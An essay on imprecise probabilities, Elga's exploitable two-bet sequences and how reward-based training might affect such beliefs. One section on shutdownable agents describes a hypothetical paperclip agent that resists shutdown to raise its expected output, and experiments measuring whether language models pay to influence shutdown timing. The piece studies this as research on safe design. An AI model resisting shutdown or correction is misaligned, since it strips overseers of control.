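# How often exploitable sequences of bets arise in reinforcement-learning environments

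## Set-valued beliefs and the bets that count against them

In decision theory, an exploitable sequence is a series of choices in which an agent that decides one step at a time can end up worse off, whatever the facts turn out to be, than under another series open to it. Philosophers have mostly used these sequences to judge rationality, counting it against a pattern of belief if it leads an agent into one. A standard target is set-valued belief, which consists of a range of probabilities instead of a single value. Exploitable sequences could also affect reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding what it does. If training tasks often contain them, reward may push the system away from set-valued beliefs, or at least from acting on them, but the push may be too weak to matter if the sequences are rare. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often they occur in training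 tasks.

### Beliefs without a single number

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. On the orthodox view, a rational agent has exactly one credence for each proposition it considers and picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

Sometimes the evidence makes it obvious how confident to be. If a biased coin has landed heads on 83% of thousands of tosses, a credence near 0.83 in heads on the next toss is hard to dispute. Almost nothing is known about whether an even number of people were born in 1984, but a credence of 0.5 is clearly about right. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) contrasts these cases with one in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. An onlooker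 has no statistics on bags like this one and no symmetry to use in judging whether toothpaste comes next, so any exact credence, such as 0.54 or 0.18, looks made up.

Many philosophers respond with a set-valued (or imprecise) credence, which is a set of probabilities, such as every value from 0.1 to 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee. Each member holds one complete and precise set of opinions and updates on new evidence in the usual way, and the agent's belief is the committee as a whole. Defenders of the view hold that the evidence is too unspecific to support a single number, however much computing power the agent has. On this view, the range is not a margin of error around some true credence that the agent would find by thinking harder.

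Set-valued beliefs are appealing partly because they can distinguish states that a single number cannot. Take a coin that has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. An orthodox agent may well have a credence of 0.5 in heads for both. With sets, the first coin gets only 0.5, and the second gets every value from 0 to 1. Defenders of the orthodox view can reply that another toss will barely change the first credence but will change the second a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this difference but doubts that it can justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin, as many people do.

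Set-valued credences also show up in behaviour. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two options will switch for a penny, but someone who can't rank them often won't, which philosophers call insensitivity to mild sweetening. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay defending indeterminate beliefs, gives the example of a person who can't say whether pausing AI development would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. This person learns that an open letter in favour of a pause has 40,000 signatures, up from 34,000. The evidence for a pause is now slightly better, but it still seems reasonable to suspend judgment.

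"Choose the highest expected value" no longer gives a unique instruction once every option has a range of expected values. Three replacements come up most often:

- Under the worst-case rule (also called gamma-maximin), the agent finds each option's lowest expected value across the set and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest.
- Under maximality, the agent may choose any option unless some alternative has higher expected value under every probability in the set. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* tentatively credits the rule to the economist Amartya Sen.
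- Under E-admissibility, which comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, the agent may choose any option that has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set. Levi's full theory adds further tests.

All three reduce to ordinary expected-value maximisation when the set has a single member (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*). With larger sets they can disagree, as a numerical example in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) shows. Machine-learning researchers have built agents that use similar rules. The agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) plan by the lowest expectation over a set of models, although the models include an offset term as well as probabilities.

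### Two bets on rain

Elga thinks no such rule is acceptable, and his argument uses two bets. Let H be the proposition that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers the agent bet A, waits for an answer, and then immediately offers bet B.

| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value at credence 0.1 | Expected value at credence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 | 12.5 | −5 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
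| Both | +5 | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For an agent with a single credence p in H, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p and bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10. The agent therefore takes A when p is below 0.6 and B when p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so the agent always takes at least one bet, and it takes both when p is between 0.4 and 0.6.

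If the agent's credence covers everything from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of A ranges from −5 to 12.5 and that of B from −7.5 to 10. Maximality and E-admissibility both permit the agent to refuse A and then refuse B. The worst-case rule requires both refusals if the agent considers each bet in isolation. Under any of these rules, the agent can end up with nothing when it could have had 5 whether or not it rained.

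No single probability justifies refusing both bets, because refusing A makes sense only at 0.6 or above and refusing B only at 0.4 or below. The agent has in effect used one probability for A and a different one for B. This problem arises because the agent decides on the bets one at a time. If it instead chose once among complete plans for both bets, all three rules would exclude "refuse both", because "take both" is better by 5 under every probability in the set.

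The rules give different results if the agent may take A, B or neither, but can no longer take both. Maximality permits declining both bets, because neither is better than nothing at every credence in the range. The worst-case rule requires declining both. E-admissibility forbids it, because at any credence one of the two bets is worth at least 2.5. Anyone counting costly choices in a training environment therefore has to say which rule the agent follows.

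Elga picked the range from 0.1 to 0.8 for convenience, and he notes that a suitable pair of bets exists for any set-valued credence. Suppose the agent's credence in H ranges from l to u, and b and a are two numbers inside that range, with b < a. Bet A wins a if H is false and loses 1 − a if H is true, so its expected value is a − p, where p is the probability of H. Bet B wins 1 − b if H is true and loses b if H is false, so its expected value is p − b. Together they pay a − b for certain, yet the agent may refuse each. For each unit staked, the sure gain it passes up can approach u − l, the width of the range. In the rain example, the stake is 25, a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, so the sure gain is 25 × 0.2 = 5. An agent with a very narrow range can miss out on only very little from any one pair.

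The classic complaint against badly arranged beliefs is that they expose an agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's stated odds but together guarantee it a loss. The agent that refuses A and B loses out only in the sense that it forgoes a sure gain of 5. Nobody profits at its expense, since the person offering the bets would have had to pay the 5. That person is not a bookie, meaning a party that picks its offers to profit from the agent's pattern of choice.

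For the case to work, the agent must also know before it answers on A that B will follow, its opinion about H must stay the same throughout, and its utility must be linear in money, so that risk aversion doesn't affect its choices. The last condition is a simplification, and Elga says the examples can be adapted to other utility scales. The condition on opinion matters because an agent with a sharp credence of 0.7 should refuse A, and if a dry forecast then lowers its credence to 0.3, it should refuse B as well. Two refusals in a record of an agent's behaviour are therefore weak evidence of a set-valued credence, or of a mistake, until one knows what the agent learned in between.

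Elga considers several ways a defender of set-valued credences could forbid refusing both bets. The agent might bet according to the midpoint of its range, 0.45, but then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true must be worth exactly $45 to it, and it acts just as it would with a single credence of 0.45. It might narrow its range to 0.6–0.8 after refusing A, but then it changes its mind about the weather because it refused a bet. Or it might refuse A while planning to take B. Elga objects to this with the example of Sally, who cares only about money but would have to treat B differently depending on an earlier offer that no longer affects what she can win.

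Philosophers have contested most of these steps, and he has since withdrawn one of his claims. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he accepts that his argument does not refute the worst-case rule if the agent foresees its own next choice. Such an agent sees that once it holds A, taking B guarantees a gain of 5, while refusing B risks a loss. It also sees that if it refuses A, it will refuse B too and get nothing, so it takes both.

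For training, it matters less whether any of these escapes is rational. *Should you go with your best guess?* may well be right that performance alone can't settle which beliefs are rational, but reward measures only performance. An agent that narrows its range after each choice, or sticks to a plan, avoids refusing both bets as reliably as an agent with a single credence. So even strong reward against refusing both bets need not produce sharpening, a change after which an agent that held a set of probabilities bets as if it held only one.

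### What training by reward responds to

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, receives a reward, enters a new state and acts again. Its policy is its rule for picking actions. An episode is one run of a task from start to end, and the horizon is the number of decisions the episode allows. The return is the total reward the agent collects. *Reinforcement Learning for Topic Models* (2023) adds that researchers usually discount it, so that a reward now counts for more than the same reward later. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) describes the aim as maximising "the expected cumulative reward over the episode". The two bets on rain would make an episode with a horizon of two, and an agent that took both would get a return of 5.

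A common way to improve a policy is to follow the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change in the agent's parameters raises its expected return fastest. (It isn't the only way: Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats policy-based methods as one family beside value-based and model-based ones.) *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes one of the earliest versions, an algorithm called REINFORCE. The agent plays some number N of episodes. For each action it took, the algorithm works out which change in the parameters would have made that action more likely, and weights that change by the return of the whole episode. In symbols, the estimate is

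(1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where Rᵢ is the return of episode i and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ. The update makes actions from high-return episodes more likely and actions from low-return episodes less likely.

The agent that refuses both bets gets a return of zero, so in this plain version of the algorithm the episode contributes nothing to the sum. The recorded rewards don't include the 5 it missed. The algorithm can correct the refusals only through other episodes in which the agent happened to accept, and an agent that always refuses never generates them.

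The formula also averages over episodes. If one episode in a thousand contains an exploitable sequence, those episodes supply a thousandth of the terms. A rare sequence could still have some effect if the stakes are large or if nothing else in training affects the same parameters. But without some idea of how often such sequences occur, it is hard to say whether training would change how an agent handles unspecific evidence at all.

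Ordinary learning is also a confounder. If H recurs, the agent will learn from reward on single bets how often H comes true. Its range of probabilities may then narrow because its evidence has improved, even without any exploitable sequence.

### Does optimisation remove exploitable patterns?

One argument concludes that sufficiently optimised AI agents will avoid exploitation, without estimating how often exploitable sequences of bets arise. It goes back to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, and Bales (2023) sets it out in order to criticise it in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* The argument is that developers work hard to make AI systems competent, keep the capable ones and drop the rest, and increasingly use AI to help. An agent that accepts a series of trades with a guaranteed loss is, to that extent, incompetent. So enough optimisation should produce agents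 that never do this, and such agents will act as if they maximise expected utility with a single probability for each event.

This argument would rule out combining a set-valued credence with maximality. That combination violates the completeness axiom, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Bales replies that immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation brings no benefit. An exploitable pattern will plausibly harm an agent only if others know about it, want to use it and are in a position to do so. If the pattern concerns some rare mineral, for example, the exploiter needs access to the mineral. Exploiters also have easier methods. Fraudsters lie, and investors profit from knowing the market better than the other side. Neither method depends on the formal structure of the victim's preferences. The effort spent on becoming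 immune could instead have gone into, say, better financial reasoning. He adds that company boards and democracies do well enough while remaining exploitable.

This seems largely right about bookies, but as he acknowledges in a footnote, events can also lead an agent through a bad series of choices with no exploiter present. He thinks this supports only a limited immunity, one likely to arise naturally. For training environments, though, this possibility matters most. A simulated business task might offer two contracts, an hour apart, that hedge each other only because its designer copied a real market. The rain bets already work this way, since nobody on the other side gains if the agent refuses them. They also fall outside his definition of exploitation, which requires a guaranteed loss, so an argument about exploitation doesn't automatically apply to forgone gains.

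Bales ends with a weaker claim that he finds more plausible: optimisation will push AI systems towards expected-utility maximisation in the situations they are most likely to meet. In another footnote he suggests that for systems built by machine learning, these are situations similar to the training environment. The disagreement is then about what the environments contain, rather than what optimisation does in principle.

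In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) treats arguments about coherence as descriptions of incentives. An agent may notice that its preferences conflict and change them, the people or processes that produce the agent may favour more coherent versions, or coherent agents may outcompete the rest. Training by reward is one of the processes that produce an agent.

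Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at the start, for evenings only. Each step looked fine to the assistant, but reward tied to the user's money and gym access would penalise the sequence. She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and she points out that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of it.

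### Why shutdown proposals depend on the answer

Some researchers want AI agents to have incomplete preferences because of the shutdown problem, which is how to design an agent that pursues its goals competently and still lets people turn it off. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, observe that the theorems which predict interference with shutdown all assume complete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which a robot tries to satisfy human preferences.

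Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. For any given shutdown time, the agent still prefers more success to less, but it has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. He illustrates this with an agent that makes paperclips. Resisting shutdown loses the agent one paperclip but makes a longer run more likely, which raises the expected total from 1.2 to 1.8. An agent that maximises the expected total therefore resists. The proposed agent compares the options one run length at a time, finds that allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at each length, and allows it.

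This agent could have sharp credences, because the gap is in its preferences. But the structure is the same as with set-valued beliefs under maximality. Some pairs of options stay unranked, slightly improving one option doesn't make the agent prefer it, and critics worry that the agent will lose out over sequences of choices until it fills the gap. Bales suspects that this exploitability argument for completeness succeeds in his setting, but notes that Thornley has argued that no such argument works for advanced AI.

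If ordinary reward removes such gaps, developers would need a way to preserve them. Cullen and colleagues use a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same run length, so the agent earns more by varying it. The updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests whether two language models will pay for influence over when shutdown happens. After training with the shrinking reward, the average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. So reward can create incomplete preferences as well as threaten them, at least in small models and simple choices. How long these preferences would last under further training with ordinary rewards depends partly on how often they reduce reward in the new tasks.

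The gap may reduce performance in any case. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions of this kind impose a high "safety tax" on performance. Cullen and colleagues found their simple game-playing agents 11% and 18% more useful than conventionally trained ones in unfamiliar test environments. This is weaker evidence against him than it looks, because they measured usefulness relative to the run length the agent chose. An agent that often picks the short run can score perfectly and still collect less than one that always stays on for the long run.

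## Formal analysis: which series of choices cost the agent reward

To count exploitable sequences in training tasks, we need a description to check the tasks against. We can start with Elga's two bets on rain. Bet A loses 10 if it rains and wins 15 otherwise, while bet B wins 15 if it rains and loses 10 otherwise. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, but an agent whose credence in rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 may refuse each in turn and miss that gain. Changing one feature of the pair at a time shows what the loss depends on.

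### Six conditions

The pair produces this loss only if all of the following hold:

1. Two or more choices turn on the same uncertain fact. If A concerned rain in Paris and B rain in Lima, accepting both could lose 20, and refusing both would sometimes be the better series.
2. The payoffs run in opposite directions, so that each choice covers the other's losses. Two bets that both win 15 on rain and lose 10 otherwise would together pay 30 or lose 20.
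3. The break-even odds fall inside the agent's set. A is worth taking below 0.6 and B above 0.4. An agent with a range of 0.5 to 0.8 may still refuse A, but B is worth at least 2.5 to it, so it takes B. An agent with a range of 0.45 to 0.55 takes both.
4. The agent's belief stays wide between the choices. Suppose it refuses A and then sees a perfectly reliable forecast. If rain is coming, it takes B and wins 15. If not, it gets 0. That is better than a sure 5 in one case and worse in the other.
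5. The rewards add up. If an episode counts as a success only at a total of 10 or more, a sure 5 is worth nothing.
6. The agent decides step by step. An agent that picks a complete plan for both bets, and keeps to it, never picks "refuse both".

Discounting weakens the fifth condition but usually doesn't remove it. If reward from the second bet is multiplied by γ, accepting both bets yields 15γ − 10 if it rains and 15 − 10γ if it doesn't. At γ = 0.9, these are 3.5 and 6. The gain is certain as long as γ is above two-thirds.

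It also matters which of the two break-even points is higher. Suppose each bet wins 10 and loses 15. Now A is worth taking at credences below 0.4 and B at credences above 0.6, and accepting both loses 5 for certain. The worst-case agent avoids this loss by refusing both. Maximality lets the agent accept both, because A is worth 7.5 at a credence of 0.1 and B is worth 5 at a credence of 0.8. So the worst-case agent misses out on reward when accepting both bets would guarantee a gain, but only an agent that follows a more permissive rule can lose reward when accepting both would guarantee a loss.

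The list leaves out Elga's stipulation that the agent knows about B before it answers on A. This matters for judging the agent, because Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, finds nothing irrational in refusing both bets if nobody has mentioned the second, although the agent would have done better to accept both. Reward depends only on how the agent did, so a survey of training tasks can include unannounced pairs. But an agent can't look ahead to an offer it doesn't expect, so it would first have to learn from training that such offers tend to come together.

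### A search with no bookie

None of the six conditions requires another party, and ordinary tasks can produce the same loss. Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and the bug is either in module X (call this H) or in module Y. The agent gains 15 if it inspects the right module and loses 10 if it inspects the wrong one, and it can also give up. Its credence in H again ranges from 0.1 to 0.8.

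| | Bug in X | Bug in Y | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect X only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Inspect Y only | −10 | 15 | −5 | 12.5 |
| Inspect X, then Y if needed | 15 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Inspect Y, then X if needed | 5 | 15 | 7 | 14 |

A worst-case agent that considers one step at a time compares only the first three rows. Either inspection alone could yield a negative reward, so the agent gives up and gets 0. Inspecting X and then, if necessary, Y would have earned it at least 5 wherever the bug was.

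The fourth condition should require belief to stay wide only along the path the agent takes. In this example, the first inspection would settle H, but the agent that gives up never makes that inspection, so its belief stays as wide as it was.

As with a choice among A, B and neither, the agent can give up under maximality but not under E-admissibility. If it instead decides on each module separately ("Inspect X, yes or no?"), it can refuse both under E-admissibility too.

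Searches like this may well be common in training, where agents look for faulty lines of code, missing files and the right page of a manual. A set-valued agent can lose reward by giving up on such a search, depending on the penalty for a wrong look. Suppose the bug is in one of n places, finding it gains g, and each wrong look loses c. A full search then guarantees at least g − (n − 1)c. The one-step worst-case agent gives up only if its lowest probability for every place is below c/(g + c). If the full search is sure to gain reward overall, that threshold is always below 1/n, and it is far below when c is small relative to g. With 20 files, a gain of 100 and a loss of 1 per wrong look, the full search guarantees at least 81, and the agent gives up only if its lowest probability for every file is below about 1%. An agent whose range for each file ran from 2% to 15% would start looking. The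 problem therefore matters only where a wrong look loses a good fraction of the gain, and it disappears where looking carries no penalty.

The search is also much easier to fix than the rain bets. Once the agent has looked in X, it knows where the bug is, and under any sensible rule it will then look in Y if X was clean. So an agent that thinks two steps ahead can treat "inspect X" as worth between 6 and 13, and "inspect Y" as worth between 7 and 14. Both beat giving up at every credence in the range. The agent will therefore search under both maximality and the worst-case rule, without having to narrow its belief or keep to a plan that it would later rather drop. If most exploitable sequences in training are searches, reward favours looking two steps ahead, which an agent can do while keeping its full set of probabilities.

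### News that an agent would pay to avoid

Looking ahead doesn't always help the agent. Suppose it may bet on a fair coin that has already landed, winning 15 on heads and losing 10 on tails. The bet has an expected value of 2.5, and the agent's uncertainty about H doesn't affect that value, because the probability of heads is exactly 0.5. Someone who knows both how the coin landed and where the bug is then offers to tell the agent whether "heads" and H agree, meaning that both are true or both are false.

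Let p be a credence in H. The coin is independent of the bug, so the probability that they agree is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. The probability of heads is 0.5p/0.5 = p if they agree and 1 − p if they disagree. Either answer therefore leaves the agent less sure about the coin, because its probability for heads widens from 0.5 to the range 0.1 to 0.8 on hearing "agree", or to the range 0.2 to 0.9 on hearing "disagree".

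In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) use the term "dilation" for cases where, whichever result an observation gives, the new bounds on an event's probability strictly contain the old ones. In a review, *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out that dilation conflicts with the familiar result that free information is always worth having before a decision.

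After the news, the worst-case agent refuses the bet because the bet's lowest expected value is −7.5 if the informant said "agree" and −5 if the informant said "disagree". Refusing yields 0, while betting without the news has an expected value of 2.5, so an agent that foresees its refusal will pay anything less than 2.5 not to hear the news. If it pays 1 and then bets, it ends up with 14 or −11, whereas an agent that heard the news and bet anyway would have ended up with 15 or −10. This sequence is exploitable because the agent is worse off by exactly 1 however the bet turns out. An agent that can't avoid the news and then refuses the bet doesn't suffer a sure loss, since it sometimes escapes a loss of 10, but it gives up 2.5 on average at every credence in its range.

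Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain why an agent with a single credence never pays to avoid evidence, a result that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Without the evidence, the agent has to pick one option for all cases, so the most it can expect is the highest average payoff of any single option. With the evidence, it can pick the best option in each case, and the average of those payoffs can't be lower. In the coin example, an agent with a credence of 0.8 in H would bet after hearing "agree" and decline after hearing "disagree", for an expected 5 instead of 2.5. At a credence of 0.1, it would do the opposite and expect 6.25.

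Listening is the better choice under every probability in the set, yet the worst-case agent pays not to listen. Bradley and Steele resolve this by treating the set as a committee whose members don't control what the committee does later. A member with a credence of 0.8 would welcome the news if she could place the bets herself. But she knows the committee will decline them whatever the news is, so she votes to keep it ignorant. In Bradley and Steele's own example, two urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, mixed in some unknown way. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble is drawn from. A bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white is worth 1 before the agent learns which urn was picked, and a worst-case agent will pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning it.

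Maximality does better, since Bradley and Steele prove that it never requires the agent to pay to avoid free evidence. For each probability in the set, the agent might go on to make the choices that probability recommends after learning, so learning might turn out at least as well as not learning, and not learning can't beat it outright. But maximality still permits paying. For the member of the set with a credence of 0.8, listening to the news about the coin could be worth −2.5, 0, 2.5 or 5, depending on what the agent does next, and a sure 2.5 less the fee falls within that range. Bradley and Steele think no plausible rule for set-valued beliefs can do better, and they settle for the weaker demand that an agent should never be obliged to pay.

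News that compares a coin with a bug has the same structure as a report from a source whose reliability is unknown. Let H be "this witness is right about the coin". If the witness says heads, H is true exactly when the coin landed heads, and the calculation above applies unchanged. Strict dilation requires that the witness might be worse than chance, which agents seldom have reason to believe about a search engine or a colleague. But the worst-case agent will also pay to avoid some sources that it knows are no worse than chance. Suppose the witness is right between 50% and 80% of the time. The agent will bet if the witness says heads and decline if the witness says tails, because the probability of heads might then be only 0.2. If the witness is right only 50% of the time, this policy is worth 1.25, compared with 2.5 for betting without asking, so the agent will pay up to 1.25 not to ask.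 It won't pay if it knows that the witness is right at least 60% of the time. Tasks in which an agent can consult a source of doubtful quality before it acts could therefore contain many such sequences, provided that the agent follows the worst-case rule and thinks ahead.

### Replies that rely on foresight

The foresight that makes the worst-case agent pay to remain ignorant also keeps it from refusing both rain bets, as Elga later accepted. Chandler proves this for credence ranges of any width in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. If the agent's lowest credence in rain is above 0.4, B has positive expected value even at that credence, so an agent that has refused A will accept B. If the lowest credence is 0.4 or less, refusing A gives a lowest expected value of at most 0. Accepting A gives at least 5, because the agent knows that it can then add B and guarantee that amount, so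 it accepts A.

Besides the two conditions Elga lists (full disclosure and no change of belief about rain), the proof requires the agent to be certain that it will choose rationally later, that it knows its own credences, that these won't change, and that it will remember whether it accepted A. Chandler considers these conditions fairly weak. They may be for an ideal agent, but reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a trained policy will meet them.

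The conditions aren't enough for the more permissive rules either. Chandler shows that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance (a still looser rule, which excludes an option only if its highest expected value is below some alternative's lowest) all allow the agent to refuse both bets even when every condition holds. Under these rules the agent can't predict what it will do about B, because the rules leave that open. Suppose one member of the set gives rain a probability of 1 and makes the agent equally likely to accept or refuse B. On that member, accepting A has an expected value of −2.5 and refusing A has one of 7.5, so the agent may refuse A. It may then refuse B as well, because another member gives dry weather a probability of 1.

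Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, raises an objection to foresight that applies to every rule. People will pay one cent, but not 99 cents, for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains in London on a given day years from now. At 45 cents they waver, and their choice has "an arbitrary flavor". They might accept at ten o'clock and, if the bookmaker lost the slips, refuse the same bet at five past. Mahtani takes this instability to be the mark of a set-valued credence. If she is right, an agent with such a credence can't predict its own answer to B, as the look-ahead argument requires.

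This is a good point about people, but it applies less clearly to artificial agents, because a programmer can build in the worst-case rule and make the agent entirely predictable. A policy that samples its actions at random is closer to what she describes, but even then the sure loss doesn't automatically return. Suppose a worst-case agent treats its later answer on B as a coin toss. Accepting A is then worth 0 at worst and refusing A is worth −3.75 at worst, so the agent accepts A and can no longer end up with neither bet. This calculation doesn't answer Mahtani's deeper complaint that an agent that reliably follows the worst-case rule isn't the wavering agent that made set-valued credences attractive.

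Others dispute whether the agent's decision rule needs fixing. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, summarizes their position: a good rule must never oblige the agent to take a sure loss, but it need not forbid every series of choices that ends in one. That may be a reasonable standard for rationality, but an agent that meets it can still lose reward. If it settles each of the rain bets by tossing a fair coin, it averages 2.5 whatever the chance of rain, half of what it would get by accepting both. Its average loss is proportional to how often it refuses a bet.

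### Sud's rule and his repaired puzzle

Sud found a way to keep a permissive rule and avoid Elga's trap without requiring the agent to predict its later choice. The agent considers whole series of choices, starting from the present one. A series is admissible if it is the best available according to at least one probability in the agent's set. The agent avoids any action that might lead it into an inadmissible series, provided that some other action is sure to keep it out of one. It therefore accepts A, because refusing A might lead to refusing both bets and accepting it rules that out. It may then take B or leave it. The agent ignores its past choices, which meets Elga's demand that an old offer shouldn't affect how the agent treats a new one.

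Sud proves that this works for any finite series of two-way choices between bets on a single proposition. Each choice has a break-even credence, and λ is the break-even credence of the last choice for which it lies inside the agent's range. Every action that the rule permits, at every step, is optimal for an agent whose single credence is λ. In the rain case λ is 0.4, where B breaks even. If B came first, λ would be 0.6.

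The proof implies that within one series, Sud's agent bets exactly as some agent with a single credence might. That credence depends on the order of the offers, not on evidence about the weather. Watching one such series therefore can't show whether the agent has a single probability, but offering the same bets in another order, or one at a time, might reveal sharpening.

After defending his rule, Sud constructs a puzzle on which it fails. A contestant whose credence in a proposition q spans the whole range from 0 to 1 chooses one of Doors 1 to 3 and then one of Doors 4 to 6. The total prizes are listed below in the form "amount if q is true/amount if q is false".

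| | Door 4 | Door 5 | Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 13 / 1 | 5 / 9 | 11 / 7 |
| Door 2 | 9 / 6 | 1 / 14 | 7 / 12 |
| Door 3 | 12 / 3 | 4 / 11 | 10 / 9 |

Three of these series pay less than another series whether or not q is true. Doors 1 and 5 pay less than Doors 2 and 6, and so do Doors 3 and 5. Doors 2 and 4 pay less than Doors 1 and 6. Each of the first three doors can therefore lead to a bad series. A permissive rule allows any of Doors 4 to 6 at the second step, so the contestant can't avoid the risk of a bad series by choosing carefully at the first. Sud concludes that he has repaired Elga's argument against set-valued credences.

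The repair works only against permissive rules. An agent that judges each door by its lowest prize picks Door 3, whose lowest prize of 7 is the highest of the three, and then Door 6, which pays 2 for certain. It gets a total of 10 or 9, and no other series of choices beats that in both cases.

In a footnote, Sud gives a simpler variant, which he credits to Seamus Bradley. The agent must add a small bonus to one of two bets it can't rank, then choose between them. Suppose it adds 1 to rain bet B and then takes A. It would have been better off by 1, whether or not it rained, if it had added the bonus to A. Maximality allows this, even if the agent thinks ahead, because it still can't rank the two bets after adding the bonus.

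The bonus case doesn't satisfy the six conditions, since the agent takes only one bet and no second bet offsets it. The conditions describe Elga's kind of sequence and don't cover every way to lose reward. It seems common sense that long tasks contain many cases like the bonus case, which a count of only pairs of opposed bets would miss. For example, an agent that spends an hour setting up one of two databases, then builds on the other without having learned anything new, has wasted that hour whichever database was better.

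### Planning without sharpening

The agent avoids all of these losses if it chooses a complete plan at the start and keeps to it. In the table below, "safe" means that the agent never makes a series of choices when another series would do better whatever the facts are. The last row is for comparison.

| Rule | Two rain bets | Bug search | Coin with news | Three doors | Bonus on one bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
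| Worst-case, one step at a time | Misses 5 | Gives up | Declines after the news, losing 2.5 on average | Safe | Can waste the bonus |
| Worst-case, looking ahead | Safe | Safe | Pays to avoid the news | Safe | Safe |
| Maximality, one step at a time | Can miss 5 | Can give up | Can decline after the news | Can lose | Can waste the bonus |
| Maximality, looking ahead | Can miss 5 | Safe | Can pay to avoid the news | Can lose | Can waste the bonus |
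| Sud's rule | Safe | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Can lose | Can waste the bonus |
| Whole plan, kept to | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Single credence, looking ahead | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The coin is the hardest test for planning. Before any news, the plan "bet whatever the informant says" is worth 2.5 at every credence in the range. The plan "bet only if they agree" could be worth as little as −3.75, and "bet only if they disagree" as little as −2.5. A worst-case planner therefore commits to betting regardless, so the news is worth nothing to it, but it won't give up reward to avoid the news either. The plan is hard to follow once the informant has spoken, because the agent has to bet even though applying the worst-case rule afresh would lead it to decline.

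Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can rationally follow a plan even when some of its actions don't look best by the agent's beliefs at the time. A policy is already such a plan, because training adjusts it to raise the return of the whole episode. Mahtani also finds that planning still answers her strengthened version of the two-bets argument. An agent that plans can waver over isolated bets and still behave consistently when two bets belong together.

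The planner avoids the loss on paired bets without narrowing its range of credences. If a worst-case planner is offered only A, it declines, because A might be worth −5. If it is offered only B on another occasion, when it knows no more about the weather, it declines again. If it is offered both together, it accepts both. An agent with a single credence would accept at least one of the bets when offered them separately.

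An example from Bradley shows that some wide-belief behaviour avoids sure loss even without a plan to protect it. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent bets on one draw, choosing red or blue, and then on a second draw after the first marble is put back, choosing "not blue" or "not red". Each winning bet pays 1. Many people prefer known odds, so they choose the cautious pair, red and then "not red". If b is the share of blue marbles, this pair has an expected payoff of 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 whatever b is. Red followed by "not blue" has an expected payoff of 4/3 − b, and blue followed by "not red" has one of 2/3 + b. Since b can be anything from 0 to 2/3, both range from 2/3 to 4/3. Neither is better than the cautious pair for every value of b, so the cautious pair involves no sure loss.

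Bradley uses this case against Sud's rule and two others. In Sarah Moss's theory, the agent identifies with one probability in its set and rarely switches during a series. In Susanna Rinard's, an action is definitely permissible only if every probability in the set permits it. All three theories handle the rain bets, but they rule out a settled preference for the cautious pair because no single probability supports it. Bradley counts this as a defect, since explaining such preferences was one reason to adopt set-valued credences. These rules are therefore stricter than a training process that rewards avoiding sure losses would require. A worst-case planner could keep choosing the cautious pair, although blue followed by "not blue" is also worth exactly 1 and would be equally good by its standard.

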